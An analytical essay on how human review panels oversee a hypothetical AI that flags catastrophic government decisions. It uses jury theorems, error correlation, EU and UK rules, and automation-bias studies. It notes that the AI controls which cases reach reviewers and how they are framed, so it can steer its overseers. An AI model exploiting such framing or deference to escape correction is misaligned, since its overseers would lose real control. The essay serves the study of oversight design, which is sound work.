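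The condition becomes very hard to meet when people nearly always follow the machine. Spanish police officers accepted Viogén's risk ratings in 95% of cases, so they could have met it only if the ratings were right at least 90% of the time. At exactly 90%, every change they made to a rating would have had to correct a mistake. Reviewers who always follow a fallible leader can never meet the condition, because they are all right or all wrong together.

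In the 20 cases where the leader is wrong in Estlund's example, the two reviewers are either both right or both wrong, so the second adds nothing to the first. They count as independent overall only because they err together less often than chance would predict when the leader is right. Other numbers would give other patterns, but this one should worry anyone designing a panel, because a panel is there mainly to catch the AI's mistakes. Designers need to measure the correlation between reviewers' errors separately on the cases the AI got wrong.

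### Four hard cases

If the minister chose a reviewer whom nobody can now remove, he can no longer threaten her with dismissal, but he could still offer her a job afterwards. He may well have chosen her to change this verdict if he filled a vacancy the week after the flag, but not if he appointed her years before anyone proposed the vaccine. Even an early choice can tilt later verdicts if he was looking for people who rarely say no, and nine members picked that way would share an outlook and probably some mistakes. Structural independence therefore depends on the rules for appointment as well as on secure tenure.

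A virologist who has never read the AI's report on a vaccine may still have learned her subject from textbooks, software and models that the same AI produced. She would sincerely call her judgment her own. But if the AI has misunderstood how these viruses mutate, she and every other expert on the panel have probably learned the same misunderstanding. She has some epistemic independence if her field regularly tests its ideas on real viruses, because the results could have revealed the AI's mistake to her. If researchers in her field mostly read what the AI writes, they have no way to discover the mistake, and adding an expert from another university would not help.

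A scientist who has attacked the government for years can expect no favors from it, but she may still be a poor choice of reviewer. Structural independence concerns only a reviewer's ties to the decision-maker, and she may owe her position to an opposition party or a rival manufacturer. Her vote may also be worthless as evidence. If she would block anything this government proposed, she would vote the same way whether or not the vaccine was safe. But if she opposes the government because her own experiments convinced her that self-spreading vaccines are dangerous, she has grounds that the AI didn't supply.

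The remaining case is a reviewer who checks the AI's evidence and agrees with it. If she reads the report closely and finds the reasoning sound, she would have caught a bad inference, but she couldn't have noticed an experiment that the AI left out. If she sequences the virus from her own samples and finds the same mutations, her agreement is additional evidence for the warning. Both kinds of checking lead to the same vote, so a panel has to record what each member checked to know how much evidence its votes provide.

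A critic who has run her own experiments is independent of the government and the AI, but she isn't neutral, because she had a view before the hearing. A newcomer who has no opinion about vaccines and learns everything from the AI is neutral but lacks epistemic independence. A coin toss is neutral and independent but useless, because independence is valuable only in people who have some ability to find the right answer.

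Disagreement is no better as a sign of independence. A reviewer who always votes against the AI depends on it completely, because we can predict every vote from the AI's recommendation. Estlund's condition depends on how far a reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI is from 50% in either direction, so agreeing one time in ten shows as much dependence as agreeing nine times in ten. The number of disagreements also depends on the cases. With the error rates assumed earlier, about ten flags in eleven are false, and an accurate reviewer would reject most of them without any bias against the AI.

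### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of "automation bias" (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

These rules concern the reviewer's relation to the AI. They support epistemic independence but don't guarantee it, because a reviewer can be fully aware of automation bias and still have no evidence except the AI's. They also do nothing to protect a reviewer from the decision-maker. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, similarly criticises Article 14 for suggesting that oversight depends mainly on how one designated person relates to a machine, when its quality depends more on relations among people.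 The Act is also vague about who the overseer should be, as McClune (2026) complains in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*. She writes that many companies use someone they already had, including senior staff they let go and now pay as contractors. Such people depend for their income on the company whose system they oversee.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule requires only weak independence between the reviewers. According to *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, both people may belong to the same organization, one of them may be the system's operator, and an automatic log of their separate checks can be enough. Separate checks may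 stop one person from copying the other, but their errors can still have a shared cause if both are looking at the same two photographs. The rule also doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the decision-maker is usually the state, if it is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

None of these requirements applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed the Annex III date from August 2, 2026.

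In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement in an automated decision. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) paraphrases the committee's standard as saying that the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. This is close to a definition of epistemic independence, and it is stricter than Article 14, which requires only that reviewers can recognize their tendency to over-rely on the machine.

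Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need real permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available. This is still not enough for structural independence, because the vaccine reviewers could have full authority to block the release and lose their posts the next day.

The committee's standard is a recommendation, not law. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also calls for stronger data protection rules on automated decisions and for an independent, statutory AI regulator. That would make the regulator independent but would not in itself protect the people who review individual decisions. The deadline for the government's response has passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

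## What is a panel worth when its members err together?

A panel of nine reviewers is safer than a single reviewer because the other members can outvote one who makes a mistake. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how strong this protection is when people's mistakes are unrelated. The protection is much weaker when most reviewers make the same mistake, and we can calculate by how much.

### Nine independent reviewers

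Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between a correct and an incorrect option. It assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is more than one half, and that members' mistakes are unrelated. An unstated assumption is that members vote for what they believe. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and this likelihood approaches 100% as the group grows.

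Suppose that each of the nine vaccine reviewers is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least five of them are. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(9,k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k), where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. Adding the results for k = 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 gives

0.1715 + 0.2668 + 0.2668 + 0.1557 + 0.0404 = 0.9012.

The majority is therefore right about 90% of the time, the accuracy assumed for the panel in the earlier comparison with an AI veto. With three such reviewers, the majority would be right 78% of the time, and with 21, it would be right 97% of the time.

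The majority's accuracy depends heavily on p, the probability that each reviewer is right. If nine reviewers are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 38% of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

Even an ideal panel will usually be divided. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that at least two members end up on each side. For nine independent reviewers who are each right 70% of the time, that probability is about 80%, so dissent alone doesn't show that a panel is working badly. About a quarter of the verdicts would be 5 to 4, and such a verdict is no more reliable than one reviewer's opinion, because the other eight votes cancel out.

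### How many reviewers nine correlated ones are worth

When reviewers' mistakes are related, we can ask how many independent reviewers would be as informative. This number is the *effective panel size*. To calculate it, score each reviewer 1 for a wrong vote and 0 for a right one, so that the average score is the share of the panel that is wrong. If each score has variance σ² and every pair of reviewers has error correlation ρ, the variance of the average over n reviewers is

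σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For m independent reviewers it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With nine reviewers and ρ = 0.3, m is 9/3.4, or about 2.6. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

| Error correlation ρ | Effective size of 9 reviewers | Effective size of 21 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5 |
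| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of estimates with related errors is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

Nobody knows what ρ would be for nine people reviewing a government's most dangerous decisions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a rough comparison, using a dataset in which 100 people judged how short pieces of text relate to each other. Simulated groups of ten people had effective sizes between 4.0 and 5.8, which implies a ρ of about 0.08 to 0.16. (Nine AI models on the same tasks had effective sizes of only 2.2 to 2.5.) Unlike the vaccine reviewers, these people had no common adviser. Kohli also counted the most popular answer as correct,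 so the figures miss any mistake that most people shared. Both points suggest that the vaccine panel's correlation would be higher. A value of 0.3 is reasonable to work with, but it is only a guess.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from case to case, not how often the majority is right. A panel of nine excellent reviewers has the same effective size as a panel of nine poor ones if errors are equally correlated within each panel.

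It also doesn't account for how the errors arise. The three invented panels below all have members who are right 70% of the time. The reviewers in the first panel are independent, while the other two panels have the same error correlation, about 0.3.

| How the errors arise | Majority of nine is right | Majority of a very large panel is right |
|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer judges alone | 90% | 100% |
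| In 30% of cases all the reviewers repeat one source, which is right 70% of the time; otherwise they judge alone | 84% | 91% |
| In half of the cases each reviewer is right 95% of the time, and in the other half 45% | 69% | 50% |

The panel in the last row is slightly worse than a single member. A single reviewer is nearly always right on the easy half of the cases, so voting can add little there. Most reviewers tend to be wrong on the hard half, and voting makes a wrong decision more likely. If the hard cases are the catastrophic ones, the panel blocks only 38% of them, even though it has the same effective size as the panel in the row above.

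Correlated errors also change what a unanimous vote means. If nine reviewers judge alone and are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous verdict is wrong about one time in 2,000. In the panel that sometimes repeats one source, a unanimous verdict is wrong 27% of the time, while a 6 to 3 verdict is wrong 7% of the time. The split verdict is more reliable because the disagreement proves that the reviewers were not all repeating the source.

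People are not good at this adjustment. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related signals as independent. A minister or journalist who hears that nine experts agreed will probably assume they judged independently.

### When the reviewers follow the AI

The most obvious source of shared mistakes on this panel is the AI. Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced a standard model of such influence in 1989, with a non-voting opinion leader like Estlund's. Each reviewer adopts the leader's view with probability r, and otherwise judges alone and is right with probability p.

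When the AI is wrong, a reviewer who adopts its view is wrong too. She is right only if she judges alone and judges correctly:

P(reviewer right | AI wrong) = (1 − r) × p.

A very large majority will correct the AI only if this is more than one half. So we need (1 − r) × p > 1/2, and therefore

r < 1 − 1/(2p),

which is the limit that *Jury Theorems* also gives. For p = 0.7 it is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29. Reviewers who are right 60% of the time can afford to follow the AI in only 17% of cases. Even perfect reviewers would fail if they followed it more than half the time.

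When the AI is wrong and r = 0.5, each of nine reviewers is right with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The earlier sum, with 0.35 in place of 0.7 and 0.65 in place of 0.3, gives 0.17, so the panel corrects a wrong AI 17% of the time, compared with 90% if nobody defers. Deference helps when the AI is right, because each reviewer is then right with probability r + (1 − r) × p.

| How often each reviewer follows the AI (r) | One reviewer is right when the AI is wrong | Majority of nine corrects a wrong AI | Majority of nine agrees with a right AI |
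|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 79% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 56% | 64% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 48% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 17% | 99% |

At r = 0.5, a bigger panel would be worse at correcting the AI. A single reviewer would correct it 35% of the time, a panel of three 28%, and a panel of 21 8%. A very large panel would be right exactly as often as the AI.

The panel sees only decisions that the AI wants to stop, so any AI error it sees is a false flag. With 10 true flags and 100 false ones, a panel that defers to the AI half the time would block nearly all 10 catastrophes and about 83 of the sound decisions, which is close to giving the AI a veto. If the reviewers instead defer to the minister, who always wants to proceed, they would let 83% of the flagged catastrophes through at r = 0.5.

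Measuring error correlation over all cases can hide this weakness, as it did in Estlund's example. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, works out what correlation a given amount of deference produces. If the leader is as accurate as the reviewers are on their own, then ρ = r². With r = 0.5 this is 0.25, which makes the effective size of nine reviewers exactly 3. If the leader is right with some other probability q, the formula becomes

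ρ = r² × q(1 − q) / (μ(1 − μ)), where μ = r × q + (1 − r) × p.

Suppose the designers test the nine reviewers on practice cases, and each reviewer follows the AI half the time. If the AI is right on 90% of the cases, ρ is 0.14 and the effective size is 4.2. If the AI is right on 99%, ρ is 0.02 and the effective size is 7.8. The panel appears more independent as the AI improves because the AI makes fewer mistakes for the reviewers to copy, but the panel still corrects only 17% of the AI's mistakes.

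In the model, reviewers follow the AI as often when it is wrong as when it is right, but Estlund's followers tended to depart from their leader when he was mistaken. If the vaccine reviewers follow the AI 60% of the time when it is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong, a panel of nine will correct 64% of its errors. So the r that matters for correcting the AI is the rate of deference when the AI is wrong.

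The cases that mislead the AI may also be hard for people. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time overall might be right only half the time on those cases. A majority vote of such reviewers would then correct the AI no more than half the time, even if none of them ever deferred to the AI.

An earlier panel can also lead the opinion of later reviewers. *Courts of many minds* (Spiekermann and Goodin, 2012) examines how courts influence one another through past and foreign rulings. If later courts mostly follow earlier ones, a long line of agreeing rulings contains few independent judgments. The same would be true of review panels if each new panel first read how earlier panels had voted on similar flags.

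### Larger groups are better but still fallible

Condorcet's conclusion that huge groups are almost never wrong fails when people share misleading evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, give the example of a government that asks economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Most of them will be wrong, however many it asks, because they all see the same figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are.

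Their revised theorem replaces both of Condorcet's main premises:

- Votes have the problem-conditional independence described earlier: they are unrelated once we fix the problem and everything that the voters share.
- On a given problem, everyone has the same chance of being right, which may be above or below one half. For any amount x, problems where this chance is 0.5 + x are at least as common as problems where it is 0.5 − x.

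A larger group is therefore at least as likely to be right as a smaller one, but misleading evidence still limits how accurate it can become. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of problems on which people do better than chance, plus half the share on which they do no better or worse than chance.

Suppose that 80% of cases are easy and 20% are difficult, and that each vaccine reviewer is right 80% of the time on easy cases and 20% of the time on difficult ones. One reviewer is then right in 68% of all cases, a majority of three in 74%, and a majority of nine in 79%. A majority can't be right in more than 80% of cases here, however large the panel, so adding thousands of reviewers to the nine would gain about one percentage point.

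The second premise is necessary. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, voters are right 99% of the time on half the problems, which are easy, and 49% of the time on the other half. One voter is right 74% of the time overall, but a very large group is right only half the time, because it gets nearly all the difficult problems wrong. The example violates the second premise because no problems have a 51% chance of success to balance those with 49%. A designer who doesn't know how often reviewers are right on hard cases therefore can't assume that a larger panel is safer.

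*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) finds the same kind of ceiling for jurors who see the same evidence. It also shows that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt if the standard of proof is high enough. The vaccine panel would have the same problem if it had to be 99% sure to block the release. If it had only the AI's report to go on, and such reports often misled people, no number of votes could justify that much confidence.

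*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) proves that a group with correlated members approaches certainty of deciding correctly as it grows, if the average covariance between voters becomes small. This can happen when people influence only a few others and nobody is too influential. That plausibly describes some electorates, but the result excludes the kind of influence a guardian AI has when it briefs every reviewer. The theorem also concerns very large populations and gives no guarantee for a panel of nine.

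According to *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), shared causes of error limit how accurate a group can become exactly when they can push the group below chance. Suppose reviewers are right 85% of the time on half the cases and 55% on the rest. Their errors are correlated, but a large enough panel would still get nearly all the cases right. If they were right 45% of the time on the harder half, a large panel would get nearly all of those cases wrong. So a modest improvement in the evidence can be very valuable if it moves reviewers' accuracy from just below one half to just above it.

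### Is a varied panel better than an expert one?

If reviewers tend to share the same mistakes, it may seem best to choose people who differ from one another and to worry less about their skill. In 2004, Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem, usually known as "diversity trumps ability", which suggests that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the most able ones. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to argue that democracies are likely to make better decisions than small groups of experts.

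The theorem has serious critics, including the mathematician Abigail Thompson, who attacked its mathematics in 2014. Its setting also differs greatly from a vote. Hong and Page's problem solvers search for a solution together, each improving on the best one so far, and all of them can tell when a new solution is better. A diverse group does well there because one person with an unusual approach is enough to improve the solution. On the vaccine panel, the one virologist who has noticed the decisive mutation would have to persuade at least four others, who can't directly see that she is right.

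Karge (2025), in *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability*, moves the question to voting. In this version, a more diverse group is one whose members follow an opinion leader less often. Suppose a group follows its leader with probability r, and its members are more likely to choose the right option than a wrong one by a margin d. Reducing r by an amount ε is at least as good as raising d by λ if

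ε ≥ λ(1 − r) / (d + 1).

With two options, reviewers who are right 70% of the time have a margin of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Raising their accuracy to 75% would increase the margin by 0.1. If they follow the AI a quarter of the time (r = 0.25), reducing r by 0.1 × 0.75 / 1.4, or about five percentage points, would help as much as that five-point gain in accuracy.

Karge compares guarantees for the worst case, in which the leader is wrong. This favors independence because it leaves out the help a good leader gives. Nine experts who are each right 90% of the time alone, but follow the AI half the time, would correct 38% of its false flags. Nine less skilled people who are each right 65% of the time alone, and follow the AI one time in ten, would correct 70%. But they would let 12% of the flagged catastrophes through, while the experts would miss almost none. The deferential experts might be the better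 choice for decisions where a missed catastrophe is far worse than a mistaken block.

Skill also matters when nobody defers. Three independent experts who are each right 90% of the time have a majority that is right 97% of the time. Adding six independent people who are right 55% of the time lowers this to 87%, because they can outvote the experts. Variety helps a panel only if it makes competent people err on different cases. *Jury Theorems* points out that the members of a diverse group can be equally accurate for different reasons. A lawyer, a physician and an engineer from three countries may add little useful variety if they all learned about the virus from the same AI report.

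### A tenth reviewer or a second source

With nine reviewers and ρ = 0.3, a tenth reviewer of the same kind would raise the effective size from 2.65 to 2.70. Reducing ρ from 0.30 to 0.29 would raise it slightly more. Doubling the panel to 18 would raise the effective size only to 2.95.

Now suppose the nine reviewers form three groups of three, each group with its own source of evidence. If the error correlation is still 0.3 within a group but falls to 0.1 between groups, the average over all pairs is 0.15 and the effective size is 4.1. With ρ = 0.3 between all reviewers, the effective size cannot exceed 3.3, however many reviewers are added.

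The nine-member panel in the earlier example faces misleading evidence in 20% of cases and gets most of those cases wrong. Adding two members would raise the majority's accuracy from 78.8% to 79.3%, while halving the share of cases with misleading evidence would raise it to 88%.

Dividing up existing evidence is riskier, because each reviewer then knows less. If reviewers who would be right 70% of the time with the whole file are right only 60% of the time with a third of it, a majority vote of nine is right 73% of the time, even if their errors are unrelated. They might have done better by sharing everything, even if their errors became somewhat correlated. Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem supports discussion for the same reason. Exchanging evidence gives people more in common, but it may also help most of them get a problem right that most would otherwise get wrong.

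New evidence avoids this trade-off. *Jury Theorems* describes doctors who each run their own test on the same patient, so each additional doctor adds information as well as an interpretation. According to the entry, even these tests can share a flaw, for example if something in the patient's body distorts them all. Three laboratories could grow the vaccine virus separately and watch how it changes. That would protect the panel against one laboratory's contaminated samples or an experiment the AI left out, but all three might miss a mutation that appears only in people.

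Adding members makes more sense when the existing ones are nearly independent. At ρ = 0.02, a tenth reviewer adds 0.7 to the effective size, compared with less than 0.06 at ρ = 0.3. It also makes sense when the new member brings her own evidence. If her errors are unrelated to those of nine colleagues whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, she adds about 0.5, roughly nine times as much as another reviewer like them. She still has only one vote in ten, so the panel will get the full benefit of her evidence only if the others learn of it before they vote.

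## Do reviewers simply inherit the AI's framing?

A reviewer can follow the AI without intending to. If the AI wrote the question and chose the evidence, she may think hard, vote as her conscience tells her and still end up where its account was leading. *Framing* means how the AI puts a case to the reviewers, including the question, the evidence chosen, the options and the wording. The argument that a panel merely inherits this framing has four premises:

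1. The AI chooses which decisions reach the panel.
2. It writes the question, selects the evidence and lists the options.
3. Reviewers' judgments depend on how it does so.
4. Reviewers have no other source of information about the case.

If all this is true, the panel's verdict seems to add little to the flag.

### How much a verdict adds

The philosopher Alvin Goldman offers a test for how much agreement adds. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count the other experts on each side. As a warning, he describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives us no further reason to believe him.

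For a panel, which upholds a flag by voting to block the decision, the test is a ratio:

L = P(panel upholds the flag | the flag is right) / P(panel upholds the flag | the flag is wrong).

Multiplying the odds after the flag by L gives the odds after the panel upholds it. The panel compared earlier with an AI veto blocks 90% of the catastrophic decisions and 10% of the sound ones, so its L is 9. If L = 1, the panel's upholding the flag doesn't change the odds.

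L can be 1 even if reviewers often disagree with the AI. A reviewer who upholds 80% of correct flags and 80% of wrong ones rejects one flag in five, and probably thinks of herself as independent. But her vote provides no evidence about whether a flag is correct, because she is as likely to reject a correct flag as a wrong one. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". If nine or even 900 people like her vote separately, the majority also upholds correct and wrong flags equally often.

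The previous section's panel, which follows the AI half the time, is only a little better. It upholds 99% of correct flags and 83% of wrong ones, so L is 1.2, and its vote to block raises the probability of catastrophe from about 9% to 11%. But a deferential panel can be useful on the rare occasions when it disagrees with the AI. This one rejects 17% of wrong flags and only about 0.6% of correct ones, so a rejection cuts the odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 30.

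In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle behind Goldman's argument and finds his examples unconvincing. One reason to doubt the guru example is that the guru's followers may have picked him from many rivals because his predictions came true, in which case their number is some evidence that he is reliable. Likewise, if nine scientists trust the AI after years of checking its work, their trust is some evidence that the AI is reliable. But this evidence concerns the AI's general record, which the odds after the flag already include, so we learn nothing new about this flag.

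Goldman holds that a second person's agreement can count if she ran her own experiment, or if she thought of objections that the first person never considered and found that they fail. A reviewer who has only the AI's file can still do the second. So even if all four premises are true, L can be above 1, provided wrong flags tend to come with reasoning that a critical reader can fault.

### One vaccine, two briefs

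Suppose that laboratories grew 60 separate lines of the vaccine virus and that 3 of them regained some ability to cause disease. The AI estimates a 2% chance that the release will start a new disease. If the country waits for an ordinary vaccine, 40,000 people will die. The AI could put these invented facts to the nine reviewers in either of two ways:

| | Brief that warns | Brief that reassures |
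|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the government release a virus that nobody can recall? | Should the panel withhold a vaccine during an epidemic? |
| Laboratory result | 3 of 60 lines regained some ability to cause disease | 57 of 60 lines stayed harmless |
| Estimate | 2% chance of a new disease | 98% chance of no new disease |
| Stakes | A new disease could kill millions | Waiting will cost 40,000 lives |
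| Options | Release or block | Release everywhere, release on one island first, or block |

Both briefs are accurate, yet nine conscientious people might well block the release after reading one and allow it after reading the other. Careful reading protects reviewers from slanted wording but much less from omissions. Both briefs give the same information about the laboratory result and the estimate, so a careful reviewer can turn 2% into 98% for herself. But a reader of the warning brief can't work out how many people will die while the country waits, and she will consider the island option only if she thinks of it herself.

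An AI that has just raised a flag will presumably write something closer to the warning brief, whether or not the flag is right. Reviewers will then uphold more flags, both correct and wrong, and L will usually fall.

Two other effects are easy to confuse with framing. *Anchoring* is the pull of whatever a person saw first. Automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that the EU's AI Act warns about, also includes discounting information that contradicts the machine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Experimenters can separate the three by changing one thing at a time:

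| Effect | What sways the reviewer | What to change in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The presentation of the case | The question, evidence, options or wording |
| Anchoring | The order of the information | Which item comes first |
| Automation bias | A machine's authority | Whether the same advice carries a human or a machine label |

The distinction matters because each effect needs a different remedy. Hiding the AI's recommendation doesn't correct a slanted brief, and even a balanced brief can sway reviewers who trust anything the AI produces. A guardian AI's reviewers face all three effects at once, because they first learn of the case from a flag they know the AI raised.

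### Which decisions the panel never sees

Escalation by definition gives the AI control over which cases reach reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends on which outputs reviewers see as well as on their competence.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a review process at a company that generates 15-second video ads for online shops. Several AI "judges" check each ad for faults, such as a suitcase wheel in the wrong place or a claim that the product listing doesn't support. Human reviewers then accept or reject each finding, but they must also answer every question about the ad themselves, even where the AI found no fault. Reviewers marked a problem with the script in 88 reviews. In 60 of these, the AI had passed the script, so reviewers who checked only the faults it found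 would have skipped the question.

A panel that sees only flagged decisions can't make discoveries like these, which limits what it can prevent. Its verdicts can still be useful, because L concerns only the flags it receives. But the choice of cases can affect L indirectly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. After fifty false flags in a row, the vaccine reviewers might dismiss the next one almost without reading it, and would then reject correct and wrong flags alike.

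The premise that the AI controls the question, evidence and options is less certain. It holds for the cheapest way to run a panel, but designers can give some of this work to other people.

### How far people follow an AI's account

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, some saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw no summary. Summaries that stressed benefits made attitudes more positive and those that stressed harms made them more negative, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries that stressed harms also reduced support for related policies, while those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on it. The participants were members of the public reading a search page, and a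 panel with a week and a stack of documents might be harder to sway.

A majority vote can magnify the effect of a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. Suppose that each of nine reviewers, judging alone, would uphold 70% of correct flags and 30% of wrong ones. If a warning brief shifts their leanings by that amount, and the leanings follow a bell curve, those shares rise to about 78% and 39%. The majority then blocks 97% of the catastrophic decisions instead of 90%, but also 25% of the sound ones instead of 10%, so L falls from 9 to about 4.

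The effect of order is clearest in a shopping experiment. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products after reading a description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after some actual reviews. Half of the participants read the reviews before the summary. The researchers edited the summaries to be positive or negative regardless of what the reviews said. On a five-point scale, a summary moved people's attitudes toward its verdict by about 0.9 points if it came first and 0.4 if it came after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them, so asking panel reviewers whether the AI influenced them isn't a reliable check.

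To isolate automation bias, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had assigned the grade and others that an AI had. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. All of them could work out the fair grade because they could see which of the five answers were correct. The teachers then entered their own grade.

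When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI, even though on average they were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade at all. Their own grades ended up about 1.6 points from the fair one under the AI label, compared with 1.4 under the human label. After statistical adjustment, the distance from the fair grade was 22% larger under the AI label. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

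The label had a modest effect compared with the error that remained under either one. A teacher who left the grade unchanged would have been 3 points off, and those who thought a colleague had assigned the harsh grade were still 1.4 points off on average. Anchoring on the number 5 may explain much of the remaining error, but no group graded the work without a suggested grade, so we can't tell how much.

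A flag is also a harsh judgment, and reviewers might defer to an AI's warnings more than to its reassurances. The evidence is mixed. Negative summaries swayed the shoppers more than positive ones, especially when they came first. In the search experiment, the difference between the effects of harm and benefit summaries was not statistically significant.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

L depends on how people respond to wrong advice compared with right advice, and researchers have tested this mostly on doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases each. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual references. For half of the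 doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those with unaltered advice.

After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If that is an average over all six cases, and the doctors did equally well on the three with sound advice, the planted errors lowered their scores by about 28 points on the other three. Every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial doesn't show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that in a study of 223 health professionals, wrong advice pushed their accuracy well below what they managed unaided.

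*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible L for one reader |
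|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.1 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.5 |

The last column applies Goldman's ratio to the reported percentages, treating agreement with the AI's suggestion as equivalent to upholding a flag. It gives a lower limit because a radiologist who rated a scan wrongly may have chosen a different wrong rating from the one the AI suggested. If every mistaken reader did copy the suggestion, an inexperienced reader's agreement was no evidence that the suggestion was right, and nine very experienced readers voting separately would have an L of only about 1.6, hardly better than a single such reader.

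These radiologists could check the AI's suggestions against the scan, yet many of them still went wrong. The experiment was unusually hard, though, because after a perfect start, 12 of the AI's next 40 suggestions were wrong. A guardian AI could produce the same sequence outside an experiment if it performed well on ordinary cases for years and then got one it couldn't handle.

Reviewers may also follow an AI that hasn't convinced them. EDPS notes that people hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. A vaccine reviewer knows that if she rejects the flag and a new disease appears, everyone will be able to read the warning she dismissed, but if she wrongly upholds the flag, nobody will ever know for certain that the vaccine would have been safe. EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that a person formally makes but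 a system largely determines. Its example is police in Durham, England, who often followed an algorithm's rating of how likely a suspect was to reoffend.

### What the ad reviewers accepted

The ad study resembles escalation more than the medical trials do, because an AI raises specific objections and people rule on each. Five employees reviewed 120 ads containing 562 scenes, with the AI's findings on screen. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product. Agarwaal and colleagues also tested the AI on 120 scenes from other ads, after people had labeled those scenes without seeing its output. It flagged 56 of the scenes and was right about 26, a precision of 0.46.

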